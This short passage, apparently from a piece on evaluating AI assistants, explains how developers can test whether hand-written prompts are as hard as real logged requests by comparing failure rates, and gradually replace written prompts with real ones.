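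Developers can also check how realistic their written prompts are before relying on them. For some rare goals that the logs do contain, they can ask people who haven't seen the logged requests to write new ones. If the assistant fails on 20% of the logged requests but only 10% of the written ones, the written prompts are probably too easy, and the measured failure rates for the missing goals may be too low. Once real requests for the missing goals appear in the logs, developers can repeat the comparison on those goals and gradually replace the written prompts with real ones.
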